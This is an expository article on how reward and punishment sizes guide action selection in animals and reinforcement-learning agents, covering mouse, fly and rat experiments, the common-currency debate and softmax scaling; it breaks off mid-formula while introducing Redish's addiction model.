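# Calibrating reward and punishment signals for action selection in animals and designed agents

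## Rewards, punishers and the choice of what to do next

An animal that is hungry, thirsty and within reach of a predator cannot eat, drink and hide at the same time, so its nervous system has to settle which need to act on first. Rewards, which the animal seeks, and punishers, which it avoids, guide that choice. Calibration means setting their sizes relative to one another. If food is too rewarding relative to safety, the animal keeps feeding in the open until a predator eats it. If danger is too punishing, the animal stays in its burrow and starves. People who build artificial agents that learn from rewards and penalties must also decide how much each outcome should count.

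Aristotle asked whether a person equally hungry and thirsty, midway between food and water, would stay stuck there. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, now known as Buridan's ass. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, built a laboratory version for mice. They restricted each mouse's food and water and held its head still in front of two spouts, one for water and one for salted liquid food. An odour signalled that a reward was available, and the direction of the first lick determined which one the mouse received. The mice did not get stuck, and over hundreds of trials they collected both rewards, one at a time, until they had had enough. Mice short of only food or only water mostly chose the one they lacked.

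Danger can change what an animal chooses to do next. In *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling*, Kamath, Lodder and colleagues (2025) trained mice to leave a shelter and fetch drops of liquid food, then added a harmless mock predator that charged noisily whenever a mouse crossed an invisible line. Sated mice stopped collecting food almost entirely, while hungry mice still fetched some.

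In *A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict*, Bodas, Demirci and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test, in which fruit flies had to cross an electrified zone to reach yeast. At 75 volts, about 70% of flies that had gone 24 hours without food crossed within five minutes, compared with only a small fraction of fed flies. Starved flies that could smell no food stayed back like the fed ones, so hunger had not simply numbed them to the shock. The team traced the effect to neurons that respond more strongly to food odour when the fly is hungry and suppress the cells driving it away from the shock. In flies, then, a need can change how much a punisher affects the choice of action, as well as how attractive the food is.

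### What makes something a reward

No sense organ detects reward in the way that the eye detects light or the tongue detects sugar. Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, a review of how single neurons encode reward, concludes that only behaviour can define it. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls defines a reward as anything an animal will work to obtain, and a punisher as anything it will work to escape or avoid. In *Motivation Explained* (2016), he sets out what "work" has to mean for these definitions to be useful.

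Many organisms move towards what is good for them through fixed behaviour. The single-celled *Euglena* swims towards light by taxis, a fixed movement along a gradient, and has no other way of getting there. A reflex is a fixed response to a stimulus, such as withdrawing a limb from something painful. An instrumental action is arbitrary, meaning that the animal could have learned to do something else for the same result. Rolls's test is whether a rat can be trained to raise its tail for food, and equally well trained to lower it for the same food. If it can, the food is a goal, and a built-in link between the sight of food and a particular movement doesn't explain what the rat does.

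Learning alone does not make behaviour instrumental. Pavlov's dog learned to salivate at a bell that predicted food, but the food came whatever the dog did. In the other classic experiment Schultz describes, Edward Thorndike's cat happened to press a lever, got food, and pressed it again.

After long training, an instrumental response may also become a habit, which the stimulus triggers directly, whether or not the animal still wants the reward. Experimenters test for this by devaluation. They feed the animal its fill of the food outside the task and then present the stimulus again. An animal still acting for the goal does not respond, even the first time, whereas an animal with a habit responds as before. This matters for calibration because changing the size of a reward alters goal-directed action at once but may not affect a habit for some time.

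Some rewards and punishers work without any learning. A sweet taste is rewarding the first time an animal meets it, and pain is punishing the first time. Psychologists call these primary reinforcers. Secondary reinforcers acquire their power by association, as the sight of a fruit does once the animal has tasted it. One trial can be enough. A monkey that puts a new object in its mouth and finds it sweet will reach for it on the next occasion, and if the object later tastes of salt the monkey may push it away. (Schultz uses "primary reward" in another sense, for food, drink and mating, and notes that animals have to learn most foods. A familiar food is therefore primary in Schultz's vocabulary, while the sight of it is secondary in Rolls's.)

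### Reward, value, pleasure and fitness

Everyday speech runs reward, value, pleasure and fitness together, but a slightly extended version of one of Schultz's examples separates them. A thirsty monkey in a laboratory earns hundreds of drops of water in a morning, each about 0.1 millilitres. The drop is a reward because the monkey works for it. If a light comes on before each attempt and half the attempts earn a drop, the light has a value of 0.5, counting a drop as 1. This value is the reward the monkey can expect from that point on. Pleasure is a feeling, and Schultz thinks the monkey is unlikely to feel a rush of it at every drop. Fitness is expected reproductive success. If the monkey will never breed, the water adds nothing to its fitness, although monkeys find water rewarding because ancestors that sought it out left more descendants.

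"Value" has a second use in the literature on appetite, where the reward value of a food is how rewarding it is to the animal at that moment. This value falls as the animal fills up. In both uses, value depends on the animal's situation, so the food alone does not determine it.

How closely pleasure follows reward is debatable. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), Rolls argues that we normally want things because we like them, and cites experiments in which people's ratings of how pleasant a food was closely matched whether they went on to eat it. Schultz argues more cautiously that pleasure is sufficient to make something a reward but may not be necessary, since hungry people will eat an unpleasant meal. The ratings are good evidence about humans but don't show what a fly feels when crossing an electrified floor, whereas the behavioural definitions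 apply to the fly whatever it feels.

### Why genes specify goals

Natural selection has given animals some ready-made responses. Chickens, for example, peck at small grains without having to learn that this is how to eat corn. Rolls argues that if every response were specified this way, the genes would have to encode more as the number of situations grew, because each pairing of stimulus and response would need a separate link. The animal would also be unable to change its responses. Genes can encode less if they specify only which stimuli are rewarding or punishing, and the animal learns what to do about them.

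Rewards and punishers save an animal from needing a separate fixed response for every situation. Suppose, for illustration, that an animal can meet 1,000 kinds of object, and that the right response to each depends on which of ten circumstances the animal is in. It would need 10,000 fixed responses, and none would help with an object its ancestors never met. An animal that finds sweetness rewarding and bitterness punishing can tell which objects are edible by tasting them, including new ones, and can then learn to climb, dig or steal to get the edible ones.

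The learning has two stages. The animal first associates a stimulus with a primary reinforcer, which can happen very quickly. It then learns which action obtains the stimulus. This is usually slower because it takes trial and error, though an action learned for one reward may work for another. After the first stage, the animal can already compare the available rewards, before it has chosen a movement.

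Rolls estimates that there are around 100 primary reinforcers, each specified by different genes. The table gives a few of those listed in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* (2023).

| Stimulus | Effect | What it indicates or promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Sweet taste | Reward | Energy, when the body is short of it |
| Salt taste | Reward | Salt, when the body is short of it |
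| Bitter taste | Punisher | Possible poison |
| Smell of putrefaction | Punisher | A hazard to health |
| Pain | Punisher | Possible damage to the body |
| An infant's crying | Punisher, for its parents | Care that helps the infant develop |
| Novel stimuli | Reward | Exploration |

Inborn rewards do not have to cover every need. An animal that lacks a particular vitamin apparently has no inborn taste for it. When the animal eats a food containing the vitamin, its bodily state improves some time later, and it comes to prefer the flavour that preceded the improvement. Social rewards probably work in a similar way, with many specific ones derived by association from a few general ones, such as acceptance by a group and pleasant touch.

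The figure of 100 is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and nobody has reached it by counting genes. Rolls allows that some entries may turn out to be learned, and that some may hold only in certain species. The evidence is much stronger for salt and sweetness than for flowers or solving an intellectual problem, which are also on the full list. The saving in genes is also smaller than it looks, because genes have to build a brain capable of learning actions. Learning also takes time, and an animal with a burning paw has to withdraw it immediately. Reflexes have therefore survived alongside the newer systems. In Rolls's account of the brain, evolution added each level and left the older ones working.

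None of this undermines the central claim that a short list of goals can support an almost unlimited range of actions. Rolls regards this as a major factor in the design of brains, and remarks that Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* did not feature it. But goals compete for control of the same body, so the sizes of the rewards and punishers have to be right as well as the list of goals. This matters more than it would with fixed responses. Food, for example, must be more rewarding than water when lack of food is the greater threat to fitness, and less rewarding when lack of water is. Researchers disagree about whether the brain has to convert all rewards and punishers into a single currency to do this.

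### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is computer science's formal version of the same arrangement. A program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. At each step the agent is in some state, meaning whatever it can tell about its situation, and it takes an action. The action may change the state, and the agent receives a number set by a rule called the reward function. A positive number is a reward and a negative number is a penalty, the counterpart of a punisher.

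The agent tries to maximise the total over time rather than the next number alone. Usually this total, the return, is discounted, so that later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a function that gives the probability of taking each available action in each state.

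A simulated forager is in a burrow, with γ set at 0.9. It can eat a stored seed for a reward of 2, which ends the episode, or cross open ground, at a penalty of 1, to reach a berry bush. Eating the berries gives a reward of 5, so the bush has a value of 5. The return from crossing is −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, which is more than 2, so the best policy is to cross, even though the penalty comes first.

The forager does not know this at the start. Suppose that all its estimates begin at zero and that after each action it replaces that action's estimate with the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. On the first trip it sets the estimate for crossing to −1, because its estimate for the bush is still zero, and then it finds the berries. If it now compares −1 with the 2 it gets from the seed, it will stay at home from then on, even though one more trip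 would raise the estimate for crossing to the correct 3.5. Learning agents therefore sometimes have to try actions that look worse.

The example also shows how calibration affects the best policy. Multiplying all three numbers by ten would leave the policy unchanged, but changing one of them can reverse it. With a penalty of 3 for the open ground, crossing returns −3 + 4.5 = 1.5, so the forager should eat its seed. The two choices are equal at a penalty of 2.5. If the forager were less patient, with γ = 0.5, eating the seed would be better even at the original penalty of 1.

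Animals and artificial agents differ most in where their reward and punishment values come from. An animal inherits its primary rewards and punishers and learns secondary ones that build on them. An artificial agent gets its reward function from its designers, who write it by hand or fit it to data such as people's judgements of good and bad behaviour. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) similarly contrasts the engineer's role with that of evolution across generations. Some researchers, however, have used simulated selection to find an agent's reward function.

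Designers often revise their first reward function. If the only reward comes at the end of a long series of steps, an agent may take a very long time to find it. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes the usual remedy, in which an expert substitutes a new reward function that gives more guidance along the way. A badly designed substitute can produce behaviour nobody intended, and the learning process does not prevent this. If a designer sets a forager's penalty at 3 when it should be 1, the forager will learn to stay in its burrow because that is the correct response to the penalty it was given.

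## Do animals compare everything on one scale?

Food and electric shock share no natural unit, yet a starved fly weighs one against the other when it crosses an electrified floor. Many researchers explain such choices by a "common currency", a single quantity that can represent any reward, punisher or cost. They disagree about what the quantity is. Evolutionary biologists mean fitness, the basis on which natural selection favours some behaviours over others. The physiologist Michel Cabanac meant the pleasure an animal feels as it chooses. Researchers in neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices, mean a number that the brain computes for every option. Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others.

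### Fitness as the currency of selection

A vole under cover can see food in the open, and a hawk is overhead. Food is measured in energy and the danger from the hawk as a probability of death, so a biologist who wants to know whether the vole should go out has to convert both into a common unit. In *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology*, McNamara, Houston and Collins use offspring. In the simplest case, an animal's reproductive value, V(x, t), is the expected number of surviving offspring it will produce from time t onwards, given its state x.

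Here x is the vole's energy reserves. If it stays under cover it burns one unit. If it goes out it gains an item containing e units, but a predator kills it with probability z. Going out is better when

V(x + e − 1, t + 1) − V(x − 1, t + 1) > z × V(x + e − 1, t + 1)

The left side is what the food is worth in future offspring. The right side is the chance of death multiplied by the offspring the vole would lose. Usually each extra unit of reserves adds less to V than the one before, so the vole should go out when its reserves are below a certain level and stay when they are above it. That level is lower when the open ground is more dangerous.

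For a small bird in winter, the value of food also depends on the time of day, because the bird needs enough fat at dusk to last the night. McNamara and colleagues simplify this by giving a bird at or below a certain level of reserves at dusk a value of zero, and any bird above that level the same positive value. Suppose the level is 10 units, survival is worth 4 offspring, the bird uses 1 unit an hour, and fetching a 4-unit item of food carries a 10% risk of death. An hour before dusk, a bird with 9 units will die overnight unless it eats, so the item is worth all 4 offspring and almost any risk is worth taking. A bird with 13 units will survive anyway, so the same item is worth nothing to it and doesn't justify the 10% risk.

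Two hours before dusk, the bird with 9 units has less need to eat immediately. If it waits, it can still fetch an item in the last hour, with a 90% chance of surviving, so its value is 3.6. If it eats now and survives, it can spend the last hour in cover, and its value is 4. The item is worth the difference, 0.4 of an offspring, which equals the expected loss from the risk, so the bird has no reason to prefer either course. If it had only an even chance of finding food in the last hour, waiting would leave it with a value of 1.8, and it should eat at once.

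The modeller works backwards, setting the values at dusk, finding the best action in the last hour for every level of reserves, and using those results to find the best action in the hour before. Nobody supposes that a bird does this. McNamara and colleagues expect animals to use rules of thumb that come close to maximising fitness in the conditions where they evolved, but that can fail in other conditions. For example, many birds prefer to incubate the largest egg, and in experiments they will try to sit on objects too large to be eggs. A bird that found food more rewarding as dusk approached would do well even if nothing in its brain represented offspring. Reproductive value is therefore a standard for judging how well an animal's rewards are calibrated, but it doesn't show how the animal compares them.

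### Pleasure as the currency of choice

McFarland and Sibly argued in 1975 that, because an animal's needs compete for the same body, some internal mechanism must bring together everything relevant to choosing an action and trade one need against another. In *Pleasure* (1991), Cabanac proposed that animals make these trades using pleasure and displeasure. In his account, the animal adds them up, counting displeasure as negative, and does whatever gives the highest total, so it will accept something unpleasant if enough pleasure comes with it.

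Cabanac and a colleague tested rats that ate only between 10 a.m. and noon. Ordinary chow was freely available in a warm shelter. Once a week the rats could also find a much tastier food 16 metres away, at the end of a zigzag maze, and on test days the maze was windy and at −15 °C. The rats ran out for short meals and hurried back to the shelter. With the tastiest foods they ate up to half of the day's nutrients in the cold, and some got frostbite on the ears and tail. For less tasty foods they went out only once or twice and stayed for less time.

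The rats did not need the extra food, so they were accepting cold for the sake of taste, and they accepted more cold for better food. This is good evidence of a graded trade-off, but weaker evidence about pleasure, which Cabanac inferred from the running.

In another experiment, volunteers sat in a cold chamber and earned more money the longer they stayed, at a rate that varied between sessions. Their discomfort ratings rose linearly with time. They stayed longer when the pay was better, but the relation was logarithmic, so each doubling of the pay added roughly the same number of minutes. Painful contraction of the thigh muscles gave the same pattern. Cabanac assumed that people left when their discomfort exceeded the pleasure of the money to come. This is plausible, but he inferred that pleasure rather than measuring it.

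A later experiment avoided this problem by measuring pleasure and discomfort separately. Twelve people played a video game for an hour and rated their pleasure every five minutes. In another session, they rated their comfort while the temperature fell from 25 °C to 7 °C. In a third, they played the game in the cooling room and could leave whenever they liked. If people add pleasures and displeasures, each person should have left when the two earlier ratings summed to zero. The predicted and actual leaving times had a correlation of 0.977 and a slope of almost exactly 1. People stayed about five minutes longer than predicted, which Cabanac attributed to the time they needed to decide.

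The ratings came from other sessions, so they could easily have failed to predict the choice. The high correlation is less impressive than it looks, because people who hardly mind the cold will stay longest whatever they think of the game. The slope is harder to explain by tolerance of cold alone, which would not predict the minute at which a person should leave. The experiment supports Cabanac's sum for a dozen people weighing two mild experiences, but it can't establish that rats, let alone flies, choose by comparing feelings.

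### One value for every option

The neuroeconomic claim is about what the brain computes, regardless of what the animal feels. According to Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, an economic value would have to be a single number that shows how much better one option is than another and doesn't depend on what else is on offer. An apple worth 4 beside an orange would still have to be worth 4 beside a car.

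Sripada (2026) defends a version of the claim in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, partly with an old argument that Sripada calls "How else?". The argument runs as follows, with some illustrative numbers added.

1. Animals choose between unlike goods, and what they choose depends on how much of each they can get.
2. Storing a separate preference for every pairing would take too much memory. A hundred kinds of reward make 4,950 pairs, and with ten possible amounts of each there are 495,000 comparisons to store. If every amount of every reward has a value, the animal needs only 1,000 entries.
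3. Goods change. If a food stops being nourishing, an animal with stored comparisons has to revise every one that involves the food, whereas an animal with values has to revise only the food's own.
4. Nothing else is known to do both jobs so cheaply, so the brain probably uses values.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, so the argument depends mainly on the last, which infers what animals do from what would be efficient. Animals may get by with something less general. The argument also doesn't establish a currency in the full sense, because an animal could rate all its rewards on the same scale, and save just as much memory, while still keeping track of which reward was which.

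Sripada also cites brain imaging evidence that activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rises with the expected value of food, money, attractive faces and other goods, and predicts the rates at which people exchange them. Hayden and Niv answer that a more valuable option also attracts more attention and prompts more vigorous movement, so the activity may reflect attention or vigor instead of value.

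Their main alternative comes from reinforcement learning. In an actor-critic algorithm, the critic learns how much reward to expect from each state. A second component, the actor, becomes more likely to repeat an action that turns out better than the critic predicted and less likely to repeat one that turns out worse. Neither component learns a value for each action. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always takes the third action, which is as good as any, but its weights no longer show that the fourth is equally good or that the second is better than the first.

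Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in which people seemed to learn in roughly this way. The participants learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. When they later chose between the poorer winning option and the better losing one, they tended to take the losing one. Someone who had learned the options' true values would not do that. But the result doesn't prove that people learn only weights, because they would have made the same mistake if they had stored each option's value relative to the average of its own pair.

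Sripada replies that algorithms of this kind do use a common currency, but in learning. The actor needs a signal that determines how far to shift its weights, and that signal is a total to which food and safety both contribute. If a trip brings food worth 5 and danger worth −2, the learner needs the sum, 3. This part of the reply succeeds, and Hayden and Niv grant that reinforcement learning presupposes rewards that can be added together. Sripada also argues that a learned policy carries information about value, because it picks out the actions that maximise it. This is less convincing, because weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0 identify the best action without showing how much better it is, and Sripada's own definition of a currency requires magnitudes.

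Whether an animal uses its currency to learn or to choose affects how it behaves. Like an animal with a habit, one that relies on stored weights has to relearn them before it stops working for a food it no longer wants.

Hayden and Niv also point to heuristics. Someone using the priority heuristic compares the options on the most important attribute and moves on to the next only if the difference is too small to decide. Honeybee swarms also choose a nest site without fully valuing each option. Potential sites differ in about 20 ways, but each scout samples only three or four of them, and poorly. Scouts that like a site advertise it to others, and the sites compete for supporters through positive feedback until the swarm settles on one.

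Sripada concedes that someone following a heuristic doesn't choose between options directly by their value, but argues that value still governs which heuristic people use. In Lieder and Griffiths's model, people learn how well each strategy works for each type of problem, weighing its accuracy against the time it takes. The model did better than three simpler accounts of how people pick a strategy. Sripada extends the idea to conflicts between brain systems. If one system rates option A at 12 and B at 4, while another recommends B without rating either option, their outputs have no common unit, but the brain could still estimate which system is more worth following.

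This account keeps a role for value, but uses it to rank strategies rather than to compare food with water, which is what the currency was supposed to do. There is also a risk that defenders will explain every choice made without values by a hidden valuation one level up. Sripada fairly replies that the models make specific predictions that could fail. The evidence so far comes largely from people in laboratory tasks, and Sripada accepts that it is not decisive.

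The last dispute is over context. In recordings that Tremblay and Schultz published in 1999, some neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes, responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Choices can also depend on the alternatives. Suppose a hiring committee is evenly split between candidate A, who has the better personality, and candidate B, who has the better work ethic. If a third candidate very similar to A applies, A's share of the choices falls sharply while B's hardly changes.

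Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, take such effects as a sign that people have no universal scale. If they had one, it would fix how much work ethic makes up for a given difference in personality, and a new applicant should not change that. In their view, people compare options on whichever value matters at the time. When several values matter at once, people have to choose one to compare on or count how many values favor each option.

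Sripada replies that context effects refute only the economist's notion of utility, a summary of consistent preferences. A brain that builds up values over time, attending to one attribute after another, can make inconsistent choices. B gains value while the committee attends to work ethic, and A and the newcomer both gain value while it attends to personality. A and the newcomer split the resulting choices, so B keeps half of all choices and the other two get about a quarter each.

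This explanation works, so context effects alone do not rule out a currency. But its values come from comparing the options in front of the committee, and they change when the options do. So Sripada has not defended value as Hayden and Niv defined it, as something an option has by itself. Ranking alone cannot easily explain Cabanac's rats, though, because they behaved as though the amounts of warmth and taste mattered. A rat that always put warmth before taste would have stayed in the shelter, and one that always put taste first would have gone out just as readily for any food that tasted better than chow.

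### A shared scale without a single currency

Rolls argues that different rewards share a scale of magnitude, so that the brain can compare them, but are not converted into a single currency. Each remains a specific reward throughout. Against Cabanac, Rolls argues that a general reward signal would not be useful, because an animal that has made its choice needs to know what it is now trying to get. Rolls adds that each pleasure has to feel different so that the animal can tell whether it got the reward it was after.

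Rolls models the choice between food and water as a competition between two groups of neurons. One group responds in proportion to the current reward value of the food, the other in proportion to that of the water, and each inhibits the other. The group for the larger reward usually wins, but not always, because the neurons' firing varies randomly. The winning group keeps firing after the competition ends, and this activity serves as the goal for action. It represents which reward was chosen, not the value of that reward.

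As evidence for the shared scale, Rolls cites an imaging experiment that compared a taste in the mouth with warmth on the hand. *A common neural scale for the subjective pleasantness of different primary rewards* reports that when the same people received both rewards, activity at the same points in the ventral prefrontal cortex rose with how pleasant they found either one. The lines relating activity to pleasantness had similar slopes and intercepts, so a given degree of pleasantness went with about the same activity whichever reward produced it. But each point in such an image contains many neurons, so the result could come either from neurons that respond to value of any kind or from separate taste and warmth neurons lying side by side.

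Recordings from single neurons can distinguish these possibilities. Rolls points out in *The orbitofrontal cortex and emotion in health and disease, including depression* that each orbitofrontal taste neuron in monkeys responds to its own combination of stimuli. Once a monkey had drunk its fill of glucose, one such neuron stopped responding to glucose but still responded to blackcurrant juice. The differences in taste preference between neurons are stronger evidence than this result, because a neuron that signalled only general value could also have kept responding to the juice, which was still rewarding.

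Experiments in which monkeys choose between juices give more mixed evidence. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* summarises the three types of orbitofrontal cell found in these experiments. Some track the value of one particular juice on offer, some indicate which juice the monkey chose, and some track the value of the chosen juice, whichever it was. Rolls's theory requires the first two types. The "chosen value" cells look more like a currency, but they reflect the outcome of the choice and may play no part in making it.

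Kennerley, Behrens and Wallis found a related signal in the anterior cingulate cortex, a neighbouring region involved in learning which actions lead to reward. Some neurons there encoded the value of the chosen option in the same way across different aspects of the decision, and also encoded errors in predicting reward. Orbitofrontal neurons did not use this unified code. A learner needs prediction errors to improve, so these anterior cingulate neurons would suit Sripada's idea of a currency for learning. The match is only suggestive, because a code that covers different aspects of a decision might not cover different kinds of reward.

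Experiments that interfere with the orbitofrontal cortex have not settled its role in choice. Electrical stimulation can bias a monkey's choices, and *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* treats this as evidence that the values encoded there help cause those choices. But *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that damaging or silencing the region has had conflicting effects. One such study, *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, found no effect.

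Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test of whether neurons encode value. Experimenters would teach an animal that one picture means 0.1 ml of juice and another means 0.2 ml, then show it two 0.1 ml pictures together for the first time. Neurons that encode value should respond to the pair much as they do to the single 0.2 ml picture. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had run this test.

That test would not distinguish a currency from a shared scale if it used only juice, because the rewards have to differ in kind. Experimenters could find amounts of food and water that an animal values equally, and record from its neurons before it chooses. If the brain converts both into a currency, some neurons should respond identically to the two offers, and silencing those neurons should disrupt choices between food and water. If Rolls is right, the responses should match in strength but come from different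 neurons, so an observer could always tell from the neural activity which reward was on offer.

Until someone does this, Rolls's argument supports a limited conclusion. An animal must keep track of what it has chosen, but it could do so with one set of neurons while another set compared general values. The two positions also have more in common than the dispute suggests. Both require the brain to size unlike rewards against one another, and both allow it to go wrong if one of the sizes is off. (Whether a single number is enough for an artificial agent is a separate question, since its designers can give it several.)

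### Subtracting the cost

Rewards usually cost something to obtain, and the animal has to take this into account as well. Rolls (2019), in *Emotion and reasoning in human decision-making*, proposes that the brain selects the behaviour with the greatest net reward:

net reward = reward − cost

Suppose food is worth 6 to an animal and water 5, but the climb to the food subtracts 4 and the walk to the water subtracts 1. The net rewards are 2 and 4, so the animal should drink first, although it would choose the food if both were at its feet. Rolls suggests that animals have evolved one mechanism that tracks how rewarding a food is, given its amount, its energy content and the delay before it arrives, and another that tracks drawbacks such as the energy used and the risk of predators. The difference between the two then guides the choice, so the animal does not have to reason about it.

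Rolls calls this net reward a suitable "currency" but elsewhere rejects a common currency. Both statements can hold if the brain calculates separate net values for food and water and keeps track of which is which. Even so, effort and danger can be subtracted from a reward only if all three are in the same units, so the shared scale has to cover them as well as rewards.

Reproductive value shows how much weight an animal should give to danger. In the vole's inequality, that weight is the chance of death multiplied by everything the animal stands to lose, so it changes with the animal's prospects. For the well-fed bird an hour before dusk, a 10% risk of death reduces its expected offspring by 0.4. A bird with 5 units of reserves will not last the night even if it eats the 4-unit item, so in the model the same risk doesn't reduce its expected offspring at all. A fixed penalty for danger can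 match the true expected loss only for an animal whose prospects stay the same. The fruit flies do better than a fixed penalty, since they give a shock less weight when they are hungry.

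## Why the sizes of rewards must be matched to one another

Rewards on a common scale can still be the wrong sizes relative to one another. Rolls argues in five steps that natural selection must set their sizes so that an animal pursues each reward at least some of the time.

1. An animal has several rewards, such as food, water and mating, and pursuing each of them adds to its fitness.
2. It can pursue only one at a time, so the rewards compete for control of its behaviour, and the largest usually wins.
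3. A reward far larger than the rest would win every time, and one far smaller than the rest would never win.
4. In both cases the animal would lose what the neglected rewards could have added to its fitness.
5. Natural selection must therefore scale all the rewards to a similar range, so that each wins at least sometimes.

In *Emotion and decision-making explained* (2014), Rolls concludes that genes scale rewards so that animals select them with "appropriately balanced probabilities". These probabilities need not be equal. Rolls expects animals to choose sexual behaviour, for example, less often than eating or drinking.

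### Food and water

Suppose food is always worth 5 to an agent and water is always worth 4. If the agent always takes the larger reward, it never drinks, even though the two values are close. Keeping rewards in a similar range is therefore not enough to ensure that the agent sometimes takes each one.

If each unit of food the agent eats cuts food's value by a tenth, the value falls to 4.5, then 4.05, then 3.65, and the agent turns to water after 3 units. If food's value starts at 50, the agent turns to water only after 24 units. The starting sizes therefore determine when the agent chooses each reward, but something else has to change the values. In animals, satiety causes much of this change.

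A moderate error in the size of a reward may do no harm. If the agent has to drink at least once in every ten units of food, the value of food can safely start at 10, because the agent will turn to water after 9 units. Starting it at 50 would kill the agent. The harm also depends on how the value falls as the agent eats. If each unit lowered the value by a fixed 0.5 instead of by a tenth, an agent that started with food at 5 would still turn to water after 3 units, but one that started with food at 50 would eat 93 units first.

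### Multiplying every reward by the same number

Multiplying the simulated forager's rewards and penalty by ten left its best policy unchanged, and any other positive number would do the same, because it multiplies every return equally. (Adding a constant to every reward is another matter, and can change the best policy.)

Multiplication can still change what an agent does, because animals and many artificial agents do not always take the best option. In Rolls's model of choice the smaller reward sometimes wins, and programmers often build in similar randomness with a softmax rule, which turns values into probabilities:

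P(food) = exp(F/T) / [exp(F/T) + exp(W/T)]

F and W are the values of food and water, exp is the exponential function, and T, called the temperature, sets how random the choice is.

| Value of food | Value of water | Temperature | Chance of choosing food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 52.5% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 50 | 40 | 1 | 99.995% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 73.1% |

At a temperature of 1, an agent with values of 5 and 4 picks the lower-valued action, drinking, on about a quarter of its choices. With values of 50 and 40, it drinks about once in 22,000 choices. This drop matters most early in learning, when the values are only estimates, because an agent with large rewards may almost stop trying the alternatives before it has learned what they are worth. Raising the temperature tenfold restores the original behaviour.

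Under some probabilistic rules, multiplying every value by the same positive number doesn't change how often each option is chosen. For example, if the chance of choosing an option is proportional to its value, an agent chooses food five times in nine whether food and the alternative are worth 5 and 4 or 50 and 40.

Rats do not fit either rule neatly. McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017), in *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, found that hungry rats chose two sugar pellets over one more reliably than five over four. The proportional rule predicts this weaker preference for five over four, whereas softmax applied to the number of pellets predicts equal preferences, since the difference is one pellet each time. But rats also fill up faster on larger helpings, which could have made them less choosy. When the same rats chose between frequencies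 of electrical brain stimulation, which doesn't fill them up, a given difference in frequency affected their choices as much at the top of the range as at the bottom, as softmax would predict.

### Rats that work for brain stimulation

Brain stimulation is a useful test of Rolls's third step because natural selection could not have set the size of this reward. As SSIB's *Ingestive Classics* recounts, James Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the spot on a table where it had received a current through an electrode in its brain. Olds and Peter Milner then showed that rats would press a bar for the current.

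Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, let food-deprived rats press for stimulation as well as for food. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* (Furlanetti, Döbrössy and colleagues, 2015) reports that rats in this line of experiments chose stimulation over food even when they starved as a result. The third step predicts this behavior when a reward is oversized. But the feeding schedule may have contributed, because Routtenberg later found that rats given no stimulation also starved themselves when they lived in activity wheels and could eat only at restricted times.

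Furlanetti and colleagues stimulated the same reward pathway in twelve rats continuously for three to six weeks, with food always available. The rats ate about a quarter less for up to 20 days and lost 4–6% of their weight, then regained it while the stimulation continued. The team concluded that this refuted the old idea that the reward from stimulation overrides the need to eat. The result shows that stimulation alone does not starve a rat. But these rats could not work for the stimulation, so the experiment did not test whether they would give up food to get it.

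Rats given a choice do not always prefer electrical stimulation to food either. McMurray and colleagues kept five rats at about 90% of their normal weight and offered them a hundred choices per session between stimulation and one or two sugar pellets. The rats either preferred the pellets or had no clear preference, and raising the frequency of stimulation made no significant difference. Yet in separate sessions, other rats worked for stimulation at a steady pace for up to an hour, whereas they slowed down when working for pellets. Five rats is a very small sample. The experimenters also used the lowest current that kept each rat pressing quickly, so the rats might have chosen a stronger current over the pellets.

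An agent can have a reward that never loses value and still pursue its other rewards. Suppose, in the food and water example, that water also loses a tenth of its value with each unit, and that stimulation has a fixed value of 3. The agent takes five units of food and three of water before both are worth less than 3. It then works for stimulation until hunger or thirst raises the value of food or water above 3 again. It starves only if stimulation is worth more than food even when it is starving.

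Hunger may not always restore the balance by drawing a rat away from the lever to eat, because it can also make brain stimulation more rewarding. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that food deprivation often greatly increased self-stimulation in rats with electrodes in a region that also controls feeding.

### Drugs and runaway values

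Addictive drugs also bypass the senses. Rolls argues that stimulants such as cocaine and amphetamine act on the brain after the stage where it computes satiety for a particular reward, so this kind of satiety can't reduce their effect. Drug-taking does have other limits. In one model that fits many experiments, rats press a lever for cocaine whenever the level in their bodies falls below a set point, which explains why they press more often when each dose is smaller.

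In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), Redish proposed a way for the value of a drug to outgrow that of every other reward. The model starts from ordinary reinforcement learning. After each reward, the learner computes a prediction error, which is the difference between what it received and what it expected, and corrects its estimate by a fraction of that error. Without discounting or later rewards, the calculation is:

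error = R − V

new V = V + η × error

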